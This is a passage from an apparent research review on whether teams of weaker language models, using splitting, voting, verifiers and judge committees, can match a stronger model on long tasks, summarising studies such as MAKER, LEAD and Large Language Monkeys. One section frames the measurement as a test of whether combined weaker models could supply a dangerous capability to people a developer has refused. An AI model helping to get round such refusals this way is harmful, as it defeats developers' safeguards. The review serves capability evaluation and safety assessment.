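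An earlier pilot with gpt-oss-20b shows why the effect of context has to be measured on the task itself. Anchan and Sen gave the model 100 arithmetic problems, preceded by up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant prose. At every length, between 3.5% and 6% of its answers had the wrong number. But the share that left out the required answer line rose from zero to 25.5%, and in 47 of those 51 cases the number was right. Repeating the instruction beside the question might have fixed most of these failures without splitting the task. On the ledgers, where each entry could depend on earlier ones, the arithmetic itself became less accurate.

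### Dividing long documents among weaker models

Splitting can also be parallel, with each component reading part of a long document and another combining the results. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate three sources of error, which they call noise:

- *Task noise* comes from connections between parts of the document that no single component can see.
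- *Model noise* is the confusion that grows with the amount of text a component reads.
- *Aggregator noise* arises when the last component combines good partial answers badly.

Aggregator noise can come from a careless instruction. Together AI's *Plan, divide, and conquer* (2026), a summary by the company where several of the researchers work, gives the example of finding the second-smallest number in a long list. If each component returns only the second-smallest number in its part, the composite can miss the answer, because it may be the smallest number in one of the parts. Each component should instead return its two smallest numbers. In the experiments, the model Qwen2.5-72B rewrote the instructions in this way, so the composites did not depend on a much stronger planner.

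Xu and colleagues tested models on documents of 128,000 tokens. The table gives scores for two of the weaker models when each read the whole document and when each read it in pieces of the best size.

| Task | GPT-4o mini, whole / split | Llama 3.1 70B, whole / split |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the value for a key | 60% / 100% | 15% / 100% |
| Find the kth largest or smallest number | 11% / 55% | 9% / 57% |
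| Answer open questions about a text | 23% / 42% | 56% / 63% |
| Name a masked character in a dialogue | 19% / 18% | 18% / 17% |

GPT-4o, the strong reference, found the right number in only 33% of the lists when given them whole. Both weaker models beat it by more than 20 points by splitting the lists, so combined weaker models outperformed a stronger one on this task. But when the task was to look up values, GPT-4o scored 100% by itself, and splitting only let the weaker models catch up.

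Xu and colleagues explain the wins with a proposition. If the strong model's log-loss grows faster than linearly with the length of the text, and a composite's grows only linearly, the composite must win beyond some length. Both may be nearly useless by then, as in the imagined ledger. That didn't happen here, probably because most parts of the list don't contain the number, so many mistakes do no harm, whereas every mistake in a ledger counts.

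Most of GPT-4o's deficit on the long lists came from their length, since it scored 71% on lists of 4,000 tokens, compared with 66% for Llama. A composite made of GPT-4o copies might well have beaten both of the others. The result matters if people with the strong model would use it in a single pass, but it is poor evidence that the weaker models have matched its ability. All these models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle 128,000 tokens better.

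Llama answered questions best when the text was split into pieces of 16,000 tokens, scoring 63%, compared with 56% on the whole text. It scored 44% with pieces of 1,000 tokens and 41% with pieces of 64,000, so a badly chosen size would have made a useful composite look harmful. Trying each size on five documents was enough to find the best one or come close to it.

The exception was naming the masked character, where the clues are spread across the dialogue. Llama's score fell to 4% with the smallest pieces. Xu and colleagues argue that when task noise dominates, a composite stays below the best achievable result however good its components are. The way the work was divided would then cause a plateau that more copies in the same scaffold wouldn't remove. The evidence from this task is limited, because both models scored under 20% even with the whole text.

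### Pieces too small to recover from

In Anchan and Sen's model, a step's difficulty depends only on context and thinking budget. If some steps are much harder than others, splitting a task into very small pieces has a further disadvantage, which Pushkin and Abbé (2026) demonstrate with two puzzles in *LEAD*. They gave the AI models the winning strategy for each puzzle, so the models only had to carry it out, and allowed no outside tools.

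Their finest division gives every move to a separate call that sees only the current position. This works well for the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs. Meyerson and colleagues used much the same method to complete a million steps of the puzzle. Errors are spread fairly evenly across the moves. With up to 12 discs, o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, had an error rate of at most 8% on any move.

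Checkers Jumping is less forgiving because a wrong move can lead to a dead end. The player swaps two rows of n pieces by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 168 for n = 12. Most moves had error rates near zero, but from n = 12 o4-mini got a few moves wrong more than half the time. A component that sees one position and makes one move can't tell that the previous move led to a dead end, a problem Pushkin and Abbé call the *no-recovery bottleneck*.

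Voting doesn't help at such a move. If a component is right 40% of the time and its wrong answers are all the same, a majority of five copies is right only 32% of the time, and votes among more copies do worse.

Average step accuracy hides such a move, just as it hid the awkward currency conversion in the ledger. If a composite succeeds at n = 11 but fails at n = 12, someone might conclude that errors had accumulated when a few hard moves caused the failure.

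Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, LEAD, lets the components look ahead. Several copies first propose the next move independently, and if they all agree, the system plays it. If they disagree, the model plans eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before it. The system discards plans that contradict moves already made, then votes on the next move until one option leads by three votes. Planning ahead can help the model see that a move leads to a dead end. For o4-mini, planning ahead slightly lowered accuracy on average but raised it on the hardest moves.

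With 11 pieces a side, o4-mini completed 14% of puzzles with one move per call, 76% when copies voted on each move, and 100% with LEAD. With 12 pieces, the rates were 0%, 16% and 56%. LEAD's rate rose to 76% with 13 pieces, even though the puzzle was longer. Each figure comes from 50 runs, so chance may explain part of that rise, but the rise fits the view that particular moves mattered more than the puzzle's length.

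LEAD accepts any move that all the first copies agree on, even a wrong one. Different moves tended to be hard for different models, so adding a second model might catch some of these errors. One move per call is also not always the best starting point. GPT-5.2 did better on the larger puzzles when it could make any number of moves before restarting from the new position. Hard moves were easier for it in the middle of a correct sequence than at the beginning.

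Before filling in the grid, a researcher should therefore try several batch sizes for each component, perhaps 1, 5 and 25 ledger entries, on ledgers that the main test won't use. The records should show the failure rate for each kind of entry and for the first entry after each handoff. If the rate is high just after handoffs, a better handoff note or larger batches may help, while smaller batches may help if it is high late in every batch. If a component fails on one kind of entry wherever it appears, changing the batch size probably won't be enough, and the composite will need a way to catch that error or a different component to do the step.

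## Repeating, voting and checking

Besides splitting the work, a composite can become more reliable by repeating it, either by having several copies vote or by retrying until a verifier accepts an answer. Both methods lower the error rate per step, which can let the composite succeed at a long task it would otherwise fail. But voting helps less when the copies make the same errors, and retrying helps less when the verifier accepts wrong answers, so the composite's performance may plateau instead.

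### The arithmetic of a vote

A component that gets 90% of steps right has a 50% horizon of about 7 steps. Suppose three copies do each step and the majority answer is used. The majority is wrong only if at least two copies are wrong. If their errors are independent, this has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%, and the horizon rises to 24 steps. With five copies, it rises to 81 steps. A strong model that gets 99% of steps right has a horizon of 69 steps, so five copies of the much weaker model would beat it.

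A common cause, such as a bank reference that misleads anyone who reads it, can decide the outcome for all the copies at once. In a simple example from Anchan and Sen, the copies share one outcome on a fraction ρ of the steps and err independently on the rest, so the correlation between any two copies' errors is ρ. If ρ is 0.2 and each copy is wrong 10% of the time, the common cause makes all the copies fail together on 2% of steps, and extra votes can't remove those failures.

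| Copies voting | Independent errors: error rate / horizon | Correlation of 0.2: error rate / horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% / 7 steps | 10% / 7 steps |
| 3 | 2.8% / 24 | 4.2% / 16 |
| 5 | 0.86% / 81 | 2.7% / 25 |
| 7 | 0.27% / 254 | 2.2% / 31 |
| No limit | 0% / no limit | 2% / 34 |

With shared errors, the horizon never passes about 34 steps, half the strong model's horizon. The error rate cannot fall below the correlation multiplied by the component's error rate, so matching the strong model's 1% error rate would require a correlation below 0.1. Better components also lower this floor. At the same correlation, components with 96% accuracy have a floor of 0.8% and a horizon of up to 86 steps. A grid can therefore show a plateau as the number of copies increases and a smooth rise as the components improve.

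But a correlation of 0.2 does not always produce an error floor. For example, a component could be right every time on 64% of steps and wrong 28% of the time on the other 36%. Its average error rate would still be 10%, and the correlation between copies would still be 0.2 because they tend to fail on the same steps. But each copy would be right more often than wrong on every step, so enough votes would remove nearly all the errors. A researcher can tell these cases apart by running the component about twenty times on each of several hundred steps and counting the steps on which it is usually wrong. Such steps may explain why voting barely helped in the running-sum test by Sinha and colleagues.

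### When the right answer is in the minority

As with the hard moves in Checkers Jumping, voting can't rescue a component that is usually wrong in the same way.

Voting works much better if the wrong answers scatter. When no two wrong copies agree, the right answer needs only two votes to win. Five copies with 40% accuracy then succeed 71% of the time instead of 32%, with ties broken at random, and fifteen succeed more than 99% of the time. In a large vote, the right answer only has to be more common than any single wrong one. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls this limit the modal ceiling, after the mode, or most common answer.

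The form of the question can therefore affect the vote. If the scaffold has the copies judge whether two ledger lines match, every wrong copy gives the same answer. If it has them compute the new running difference, the wrong copies may give different numbers.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used voting to solve the Towers of Hanoi with 20 discs. The player may move only one disc at a time and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D discs takes 2^D − 1 moves, or 1,048,575 for 20 discs. In earlier tests they cite, leading reasoning models working alone were reliable only up to five or six discs, which take at most 63 moves.

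The MAKER system uses a separate model call for every move. Each call receives the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returns one move and the new position. The next call starts from that position.

MAKER keeps drawing answers for a move until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. If the component is right with probability p, and all its wrong answers agree, the right answer wins with probability

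1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

This comes from the gambler's ruin problem, since the right answer's lead goes up or down by one with each vote until it reaches k or −k. With p = 0.9 and k = 3, the error rate is 0.14% and the horizon is about 506 steps. That horizon is twice that of a fixed vote among seven copies, yet the rule uses only 3.7 votes per step on average because it adds votes only when the copies disagree.

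The lead needed for a given chance of overall success grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. The average number of calls per step is about k/(2p − 1). The table applies these formulas to a composite meant to complete the whole task 90% of the time.

| Step accuracy | Calls per step, 1,000-step task | Calls per step, million-step task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 115 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 4 |
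| 0.999 | 2 | 3 |

At an accuracy of 0.9, a task a thousand times longer needs about 1,600 times as many calls, so the number of calls grows only slightly faster than the length. Accuracy matters much more near one half, because the right answer's lead in the vote builds very slowly there. For the million-step task, a component with 0.9 accuracy is cheaper overall than one with 0.99 if each call costs less than about 40% as much.

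Voting also works better on small pieces, because two answers count as the same only if they match exactly, and long answers rarely do. At 99% accuracy per move, asking for 100 moves per call would roughly double the cost of the million-step task, and asking for 1,000 would multiply it by more than 10,000. On a ledger, handoff costs would limit how small the pieces could usefully be.

To choose a model, Meyerson and colleagues first measured accuracy on random moves from the puzzle, which was easy because the right move is known for every position. Some relatively small models that don't reason at length were about as accurate as more advanced reasoning models. Of the proprietary models, OpenAI's o3-mini made the fewest errors and GPT-4.1 nano cost the least per token, but GPT-4.1 mini had the lowest projected cost for the whole task. The open-weight gpt-oss-20b would have cost even less,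 but they found its provider's service less reliable. They calculated that GPT-4.1 mini needed a lead of three votes for a 95% chance of success, and by their formula the same lead is enough for any error rate up to about 0.36%.

MAKER completed the puzzle without a single wrong move. Most moves needed only three votes, and the number still undecided fell steeply with each further round, but move 10,241 took 18 votes. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model read the list of discs on one peg from the wrong end. It treated disc 14 as the top disc, when disc 2 was, and illegally moved disc 13 onto that peg. The wrong answers gave two different positions, which split their votes. If they had agreed, the vote would have been closer.

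The errors were therefore not fully independent, even on such a uniform task. Before the main run, GPT-4.1 mini had done the same 10,000 moves twice without getting any move wrong both times, but that is weak evidence of independence. If each run had contained 20 errors, a correlation of 0.1 would have produced only about two shared ones. The full run was more informative. If the errors had been independent, the first two votes would both have been wrong on one or two moves at most. Meyerson and colleagues found many more such moves when they accepted very long answers and repaired badly formatted ones.

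MAKER discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Ordinary answers were wrong about once in a thousand times, but answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about one time in ten. Such answers were so rare that discarding them hardly changed average accuracy, but it did more to reduce the number of moves on which both of the first two votes were wrong.

The main objection to treating this as a test of long tasks is that the prompt supplied the entire plan. It told the model to move the smallest disc one peg clockwise if the previous move had not involved that disc, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. Meyerson and colleagues say that they deliberately tested execution alone. The handoff between calls was also unusually easy, because three short lists of numbers describe the complete position and each call could pass on everything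 that mattered.

The single models in the earlier tests used neither one-move calls nor voting. A stronger model in the same scaffold would presumably have succeeded too, but cost more. The run shows that cheap models can carry out an extremely long plan, but not that they could have made the plan or handled a task whose state is hard to summarise. In a preliminary experiment, copies of GPT-4.1 mini voted on how to split multiplication problems as well as on the answers. They solved all the five-digit problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones. This is a small step towards planning, although the model's training data probably included standard methods of multiplication.

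*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026), which applies the mathematics of error-correcting codes to AI systems, interprets the run as splitting combined with cross-checking at every step. It describes the match as only structural. Its theory covers missing answers but not confidently wrong ones, which are the main threat to a vote.

### How many independent votes a team is worth

If errors overlap, thirty copies provide less evidence than thirty independent judges. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, express this as an effective team size,

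N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where N is the number of copies and ρ is the correlation between them. With a correlation of 0.2, thirty copies are worth about 4.4 independent ones, and no team can be worth more than five.

They measure ρ in two ways. The first uses how often two copies give the same answer. The second uses only whether each copy was right or wrong, which is closer to what voting arithmetic requires. By the first measure, thirty copies that all agree on the right answer have an effective size of one, even though every copy succeeded.

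The correlation can change as a team grows, so Bertalanič and Fortuna model it as ρ = cN^(−β), where c sets the level of correlation and β sets how quickly it falls. The effective size levels off at 1/c if β is zero, keeps growing but more slowly than the team if β is between zero and one, and grows roughly in proportion to the team if β is one or more.

This is useful because a small pilot can estimate both numbers. When fitted to teams of up to five, the law predicted the results for teams of up to thirty with an average error of at most 12%, while the alternatives tested were off by at least 31%. These predictions are better evidence for the law than its close fit to the data, since many two-parameter curves can fit a smooth decline.

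Thirty copies of Qwen2.5-7B that debated their answers had an effective size of only about 1.2 on hard multiple-choice questions and 1.8 on hard mathematical word problems. When each copy revised its answer to the word problems without seeing the others' answers, the effective size rose to about 6 because the answers were more varied. But much of the added variety came from different wrong answers, so the team still hit a hard ceiling on the measure based on whether answers were right or wrong.

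The experiment also included a placebo, in which each copy received answers to unrelated questions instead of the other copies' answers. On the word problems, the placebo worked about as well as letting copies reconsider their own answers, so most of the apparent benefit of debate came from having a second try. Only mixing models from different developers lowered c enough to exceed the ceiling. A test that uses copies of a single model may therefore underestimate what a varied set of weak models can do together.

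Effective size is still an imperfect guide to accuracy. In the example with a common cause, the correlation of 0.2 limits the team to five effective copies. Five independent copies with 90% accuracy would have a horizon of 81 steps, but the actual team's horizon can't exceed 34. The formula matches the variance of the copies' average, which is a poor measure of how often they all fail together. For mixed teams, Bertalanič and Fortuna mispredicted accuracy by up to about 7 points. They also used question-and-answer tasks, so their constants may not apply to long tasks.

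Adding copies can lower accuracy. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested teams of one to eight copies that spoke in turn for three rounds, after which the first copy wrote the answer. With models of 70 and 72 billion parameters, accuracy often rose and then fell as the team grew. Models with 7 and 8 billion parameters did not benefit from larger teams. The pattern was the same when they padded the conversations to equal length for every team size, and they attribute it to coordination overhead rather than to long text.

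Li and colleagues have little evidence that the exact shape is an inverted U. In the padded test, accuracy on abstract algebra was 61% with two copies, 73% with four and 65% with eight. Each subject had only 17 questions, asked three times, so the four-copy team gave just six more correct answers out of 51 than the two-copy team. Li and colleagues also claim an inverted U only for systems in which at least two team sizes do as well as one copy, which partly builds the initial rise into the result. The copies didn't vote, so the decline doesn't show that voting fails.

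As more copies of a model vote, accuracy can follow an inverted U even if the copies don't coordinate. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 40% of the time on the other half, where its wrong answers are all the same. Average accuracy is 65% with one copy, 66% with three and 65% with five, and it approaches 50% as more are added. Three copies already fix most of the errors on the easy questions, so adding more mainly lowers accuracy on the hard ones.

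### Retrying until a check passes

A perfect verifier is more powerful than a vote because only one attempt has to be right. If a component is right 90% of the time and gets a second attempt whenever the verifier rejects the first, it fails on 1% of steps, the same rate as the strong model. A component with 40% accuracy reaches about the same failure rate if it is allowed nine attempts. It doesn't matter if several attempts give the same wrong answer, since the verifier rejects them all.

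*Coverage* is the fraction of problems on which at least one attempt is right. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured it on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software repairs. The coverage of the open-weight model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time, which combined two stronger models, scored 43% with one attempt.

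Several attempts by a weaker model could also be cheaper than one attempt by a stronger model. In the same scaffold, five attempts by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the repairs for $10.80 in total, while one attempt by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. But a repair counted as solved if any attempt passed the benchmark's own tests, and someone without those tests would still have to choose which attempt to use.

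Selecting one answer from many attempts can lose most of the gain from making them. Brown and colleagues increased the number of attempts Llama-3-8B-Instruct made at each of a set of mathematics problems from 100 to 10,000. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. When they selected answers by majority vote or with reward models, which are models trained to score answers, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%.

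Some models may also be unable to solve certain problems however many times they try. All eight models in the Pythia family, the largest with 12 billion parameters, solved none of a set of competitive programming problems with 10,000 attempts at each problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models were trained on too little code. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of the same problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000, so a very low first score doesn't show whether repetition will help.

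Checks can also guide a model during a task. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), models made moves in logic puzzles, checked the board for broken rules and corrected their mistakes. The gain over answering directly ranged from about 5 percentage points for some strong reasoners to 30 for a model that does no internal reasoning. But GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting gained 29 points, from 27% to 56%, so large gains are not limited to weaker models.

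### What false acceptances cost

Most verifiers sometimes accept a wrong answer. A script that compares a ledger batch with the bank's total, for example, will miss two errors that cancel out. Let a be the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong answer, and assume it accepts every right one. Among accepted answers, the share that are wrong is then

(1 − p)a / (p + (1 − p)a).

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this from Bayes' theorem and shows that the share rises as the model gets weaker. The formula doesn't include the number of attempts, so more attempts cannot lower the share when the steps are equally difficult. The table shows the consequences for three components with unlimited attempts.

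| Step accuracy, one attempt | 50% horizon if the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers | Highest false-acceptance rate that still matches a 99% model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 63 steps | 9% |
| 0.6 | 11 steps | 1.5% |
| 0.4 | 5 steps | 0.7% |

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), first released as *Inference Scaling fLaws*, found this limit on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. The original tests served as the verifier, and a much larger set of hidden tests determined whether accepted programs were correct. Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones. Several of the models would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts.

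The formula predicts some of this pattern even if every model's wrong programs are equally likely to pass the tests, so the result doesn't prove that weaker models make errors that tests are more likely to miss. The limit also depends on the verifier, so better tests would raise it. Stroebl and colleagues found that tasks with poor tests caused most of the effect.

They also estimated how many attempts are worth making when mistakes are harmful. If accepting a wrong program does four times as much harm as accepting a right one does good, the best number was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computation is free. The model solves easy tasks in the first few attempts, so later attempts go to hard tasks, where a program that finally passes is more likely to be wrong. For some models this risk grew slowly, and the best number of attempts was much higher when mistakes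 did little harm.

A verifier built from the same model as the component may miss the same errors. Anchan and Sen model this by multiplying the share of errors the verifier catches by one minus its dependence on the component. With a dependence of 0.5, a verifier that catches 90% of errors in general would catch only 45% of the component's.

Several different verifiers can work better than one. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) describes Weaver, which combines the scores of many weak verifiers. With models of about 8 billion parameters, Weaver came within 1.6% of a majority vote among answers from a 70-billion-parameter model.

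The grid can also vary verifier strength. *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) does this for programming tasks, using one verifier that accepts everything, three that reject about 25%, 50% and 75% of wrong programs, and others built from public and private tests. A researcher can avoid running every combination by running a pilot first. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) estimates verifier errors and the correlations between models from a small sample, then uses these estimates to decide how many attempts and checks to run.

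### When a committee can match a stronger model

Without a reliable verifier, weak models have to judge one another's work. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, worked out when this can succeed. At each step, k attempts produce candidates. *Critics* reject bad ones, and *comparators* choose between pairs of those that remain. The chance that the whole task fails is then at most

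L × (B + R + k²e^(−βm − 2rσ²)),

where L is the number of steps. B is the chance that the components are unable to produce a useful candidate at all, which Sunkaraneni and colleagues call a blind spot. R is the chance that they could produce one but don't in k attempts. The last term is the chance of choosing badly. It falls with the number of critic checks, m, and comparisons, r. It also depends on how often a critic rejects a bad candidate, β, and on how far above one half a comparator's accuracy is, σ.

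More attempts reduce R and more judging reduces the last term, but neither reduces B. The judges can be quite weak. A comparator that picks the better candidate only 60% of the time reaches 99% accuracy with about 130 votes, if the votes are independent and it has this advantage on every pair. More votes don't help if the comparator always picks the same wrong candidate, which is the shared-error problem again.

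GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, solved 67.0% of the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt at each. With eight attempts, at least one was right on 79.0% of the tasks. The committee chose among the eight without seeing the hidden tests and scored 76.4%, which gave it 78% of the gain over a single attempt that perfect selection would have achieved.

Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, reportedly scored 76.4% with a single attempt per task, at a similar cost of about $1.05 per task. The committee thus matched a stronger model on realistic work, although Sunkaraneni and colleagues warn that the costs and settings are not directly comparable. The committee also had to close a gap of only 9.4 points, and the stronger model did not get eight attempts.

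Going beyond that score would have been much harder. None of the eight attempts was right on 89% of the tasks that the committee failed, so better judges could not have helped on those tasks. Doubling the attempts to sixteen raised coverage only from 79.0% to 79.2%. This looks like a plateau, so this component in this scaffold probably could not match a reference that scored 90%.

Judges also need enough information. In a fixed set of attempts from Qwen3.6-27B, at least one attempt was correct for 79.2% of problems, but the answers the judges selected scored only 67.0%. When the judges could read the rest of the program being repaired, the score rose to 69.6%, and their average accuracy on pairs of right and wrong repairs rose from 54% to 59%.

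These experiments mostly tested choosing among finished answers, so they don't show whether a committee can keep choosing well throughout a long task. The bound is a reason for caution, because a longer task is more likely to include a step that none of the components can do. If none of them can do a randomly chosen 1% of ledger entries, the composite's 50% horizon cannot exceed 69 entries, however many attempts and judges it uses.

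## Comparing the composite fairly with a strong model

Copies of GPT-5.4 nano matched Claude Opus 4.5 on software repair, but they had eight attempts at each task and Opus had one. Whether a composite matches a stronger model depends on the resources and help each gets.

### Equal tokens, equal money or no limit

A comparison at equal tokens shows which system gets more out of the same amount of computation. A comparison at equal cost shows who could afford the result, since a token from a small model may cost a small fraction of one from a large model. A comparison with an unlimited budget tests whether the components can reach the capability at all.

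Suppose a composite spends $12 on each attempt at a ledger and gets it right 30% of the time, while the strong reference spends $2 and gets it right 60% of the time. If a script can recognise a correct ledger and every attempt has the same chance of success, a correct ledger costs $40 on average from the composite and $3.33 from the reference. A charity with access to both would use the reference, but one without access to the reference only needs to know whether it can afford $40.

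A test of whether weaker models can supply a dangerous capability therefore needs the unlimited comparison, because a composite that does much worse than the reference at equal tokens may still give the capability to people whom the developer has refused. The test also needs the equal-token comparison, because efficiency determines how fast the number of tokens needed grows with task length. If the composite has a step accuracy of 0.997 and the reference 0.998, each needs about two attempts to produce a correct ledger of 250 entries. For 2,000 entries, the composite needs about 400 attempts and the reference about 55. With no limit on tokens, both would count as able to do the job.

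Since nobody can run an unlimited budget, a researcher can keep quadrupling the budget until success stops rising or the cost exceeds what a real user would pay, then publish the whole curve. *AgentBalance* (2025) compares team designs in this way at four token budgets. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, its own design led a rival by 10 points at the smallest budget (72% to 62%), but led a different rival by only about one point at the largest (88% to 87%).

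The researcher also has to decide which tokens to count. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested customer-service agents that talk to a simulated customer. In their pilot, a single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote. Members of a team reread much of the same text, so a limit on total tokens would mostly have penalised the team for repeated reading. Yang and Shi instead limited written tokens, including hidden reasoning and messages between members. They first ran the single agent without a limit and found how many written tokens were enough for three-quarters of its runs. They then set the team's limit at four times that number.

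The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of 13 combinations of model and type of business, and tied in the other. With Gemini 3 Flash on telecom support, the team scored 11% against the single agent's 91%, but 68% of its runs ended because they ran out of tokens. The score is therefore weak evidence of what the team could do with more tokens, although it passed only a third of the runs it finished. Yang and Shi removed the token limit for three combinations, where the single agent scored about 45% or less. In those, the team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens. The team was also badly designed, since its planner could not see the tools' definitions. Only about a quarter of the planner's orders to change a record went through exactly as written.

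Two runs with similar token totals can differ several-fold in price because providers charge much less for text they have stored from an earlier call, as *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) points out. Prices also change, so it helps to publish the count of each kind of token.

Teams don't always use more tokens than single agents. According to *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), single agents in a competition on industrial tasks used nearly twice as many tokens as teams, because the single agents' tasks included the kind that required the most tokens.

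A single agent may not be able to use a bigger budget. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot on value-added tax, gave the single agent a longer role description, an instruction to make notes and three worked examples. Its token use rose by about a tenth and its accuracy by one point at most, which left it 6.5 points behind the team. With only 40 cases, the pilot was too small to show whether the team won because of its extra members or its extra tokens.

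### One better agent or many

Liu, Kong and Pei (2026), in *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, tried to predict when it is better to spend a fixed budget on many agents than on one. Their January paper mainly treats yes-or-no questions. It measures accuracy by its *bias*, which is twice the accuracy minus one, so guessing has a bias of 0 and perfection a bias of 1. The theory uses five quantities:

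- β, how fast one agent improves with computation. If the agent spends x, its bias is proportional to x^β.
- γ, the reliability of messages, which rises with their length. If the receiver misreads a share ε of them, γ = 1 − 2ε.
- ρ, the correlation between the agents' errors.
- W, the most text an agent can read at once.
- B, the total budget, for instance in tokens.

In a star, every agent reports to one central agent, which can read only a limited number of reports. If it can read 128,000 tokens and each report takes 1,000, at most 128 agents can report to it. Beyond that, extra money can only be spent on stronger agents, or on longer reports from fewer agents.

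In a chain, each agent passes an answer to the next without adding evidence, and every handoff multiplies the bias by γ. If receivers misread 5% of messages, ten handoffs reduce an answer's accuracy from 90% to 64%. Each agent in a ledger relay does new work, but the balance it inherits can lose accuracy in the same way.

In a tree, agents vote in small groups, and the groups' answers become votes in further groups. Each layer multiplies a small bias by about

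α = γ(ρ + (1 − ρ)c),

where c is 1.5 for groups of three and 1.875 for groups of five. If α is 1 or less, adding layers drives accuracy towards a coin toss. If it is more than 1, a weak signal grows and then levels off, below 100% unless the messages are perfect. The table applies the theory to groups of five.

| Messages misread | Error correlation | α | Accuracy of a very deep tree | One agent wins if doubling its computation raises its bias by more than |
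|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2 | 1.53 | 99% | 20% |
| 5% | 0.6 | 1.22 | 92% | 9% |
| 20% | 0.2 | 1.02 | 65% | 1% |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.81 | 50% | 0% |

In the first row, agents that are right 60% of the time reach 65% accuracy in a group of five, 72% with 25 agents and 81% with 125. In the third row, even agents that start at 90% would end up at 65%, because misread messages introduce more errors than voting corrects.

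The last column comes from comparing two growth rates. While the signal is still small, N agents in groups of b multiply the bias by N^s, where s = ln(α)/ln(b). Spending N times as much on one agent multiplies it by N^β. The tree can therefore pull ahead only if s is greater than β. Liu and colleagues also prove that s is never above one half, so doubling the number of agents raises the bias by at most 41%. When the tree can win, the best amount to spend on each agent's own work is

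x = βk/(s − β),

where k is the cost of messages per agent. With β = 0.1, the first row's s of 0.26 and messages costing 500 tokens per agent, each agent should get about 300 tokens. As β approaches s, the best team has fewer and stronger agents.

The theory produces a rise, a plateau and a collapse as the tree gets deeper. It describes a single question and has no term for task length, so it does not predict the same pattern as tasks get longer. Its β describes giving the same model more computation, whereas the strong reference is a different model. The theory is therefore relevant to the equal-token comparison but does not settle whether any number of weak agents could match the reference.

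Liu and colleagues checked their formula only on synthetic data. They simulated groups of five in which 20% of messages were misread and agents were right 52.5% of the time, and raised the correlation from 0 to 0.8. The simulated accuracy closely matched the formula, which predicts a change from growth to collapse at a correlation of 0.24. The simulation used the theory's assumptions, so the match confirms the algebra but does not show that AI systems behave this way. The shallower of the two simulated trees had ten layers, which would require nearly 10 million real agents. Liu and colleagues also argue that the theory fits the findings of Kim and colleagues, but they did not estimate β, γ or ρ from that study.

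The theory seems too generous to copies of a single model because it assumes that shared errors occur independently in each group. Under that assumption, a deep enough tree with perfect messages is always right, even at a correlation of 0.9. But if every copy treats refunds as payments, every group gives the same wrong answer and so does the whole tree. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation may vary with depth. They present the theory as a way to diagnose what limits a team, and a pilot could estimate β, γ and ρ to do this.

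### Small agents against a large one

Żywot, Chen and de Rijke (2026), in *Can Small Agent Collaboration Beat a Single Big LLM?*, compared small Qwen3 models with a larger one on 165 GAIA questions. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 18% when it could search the web, run code and store findings in an external memory. A 32-billion-parameter model without these tools scored 13%. The small model scored higher only because the larger one had no tools. With the same tools and roles, the larger model scored between 21% and 25%, depending on how much it reasoned.

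In a fuller version of the study, *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, both sides had tools. The composite used an 8-billion-parameter model as the orchestrator and copies of the same model to search the web, write code and read files. The 32-billion-parameter model called the tools directly. Both scored 23.0% on GAIA. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the composite scored 55% and the larger model 45%.

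The abstract claims that small systems "consistently outperform" much larger single agents. The conclusion says they "match or exceed" them, which fits a tie better. GAIA has 165 questions, so the true difference there could be about nine points either way. The lead on AIME is six problems out of 60.

That lead probably didn't come from collaboration. Once Żywot and colleagues let the orchestrator think before acting, it stopped calling tools on AIME, so its helpers contributed nothing. The orchestrator also worked from a short record of earlier steps, while the 32-billion-parameter model used its whole history. Without that record, the composite's AIME score fell from 55% to 37%, a larger drop than its lead over the 32-billion-parameter model. The larger model might have gained just as much from the same kind of record.

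The composite took 15 seconds per GAIA question, against 90 for the large model. An 8-billion-parameter model that called the tools directly took 53 seconds, so the scaffold and the smaller model both contributed to the speedup.

### Three baselines to ask for

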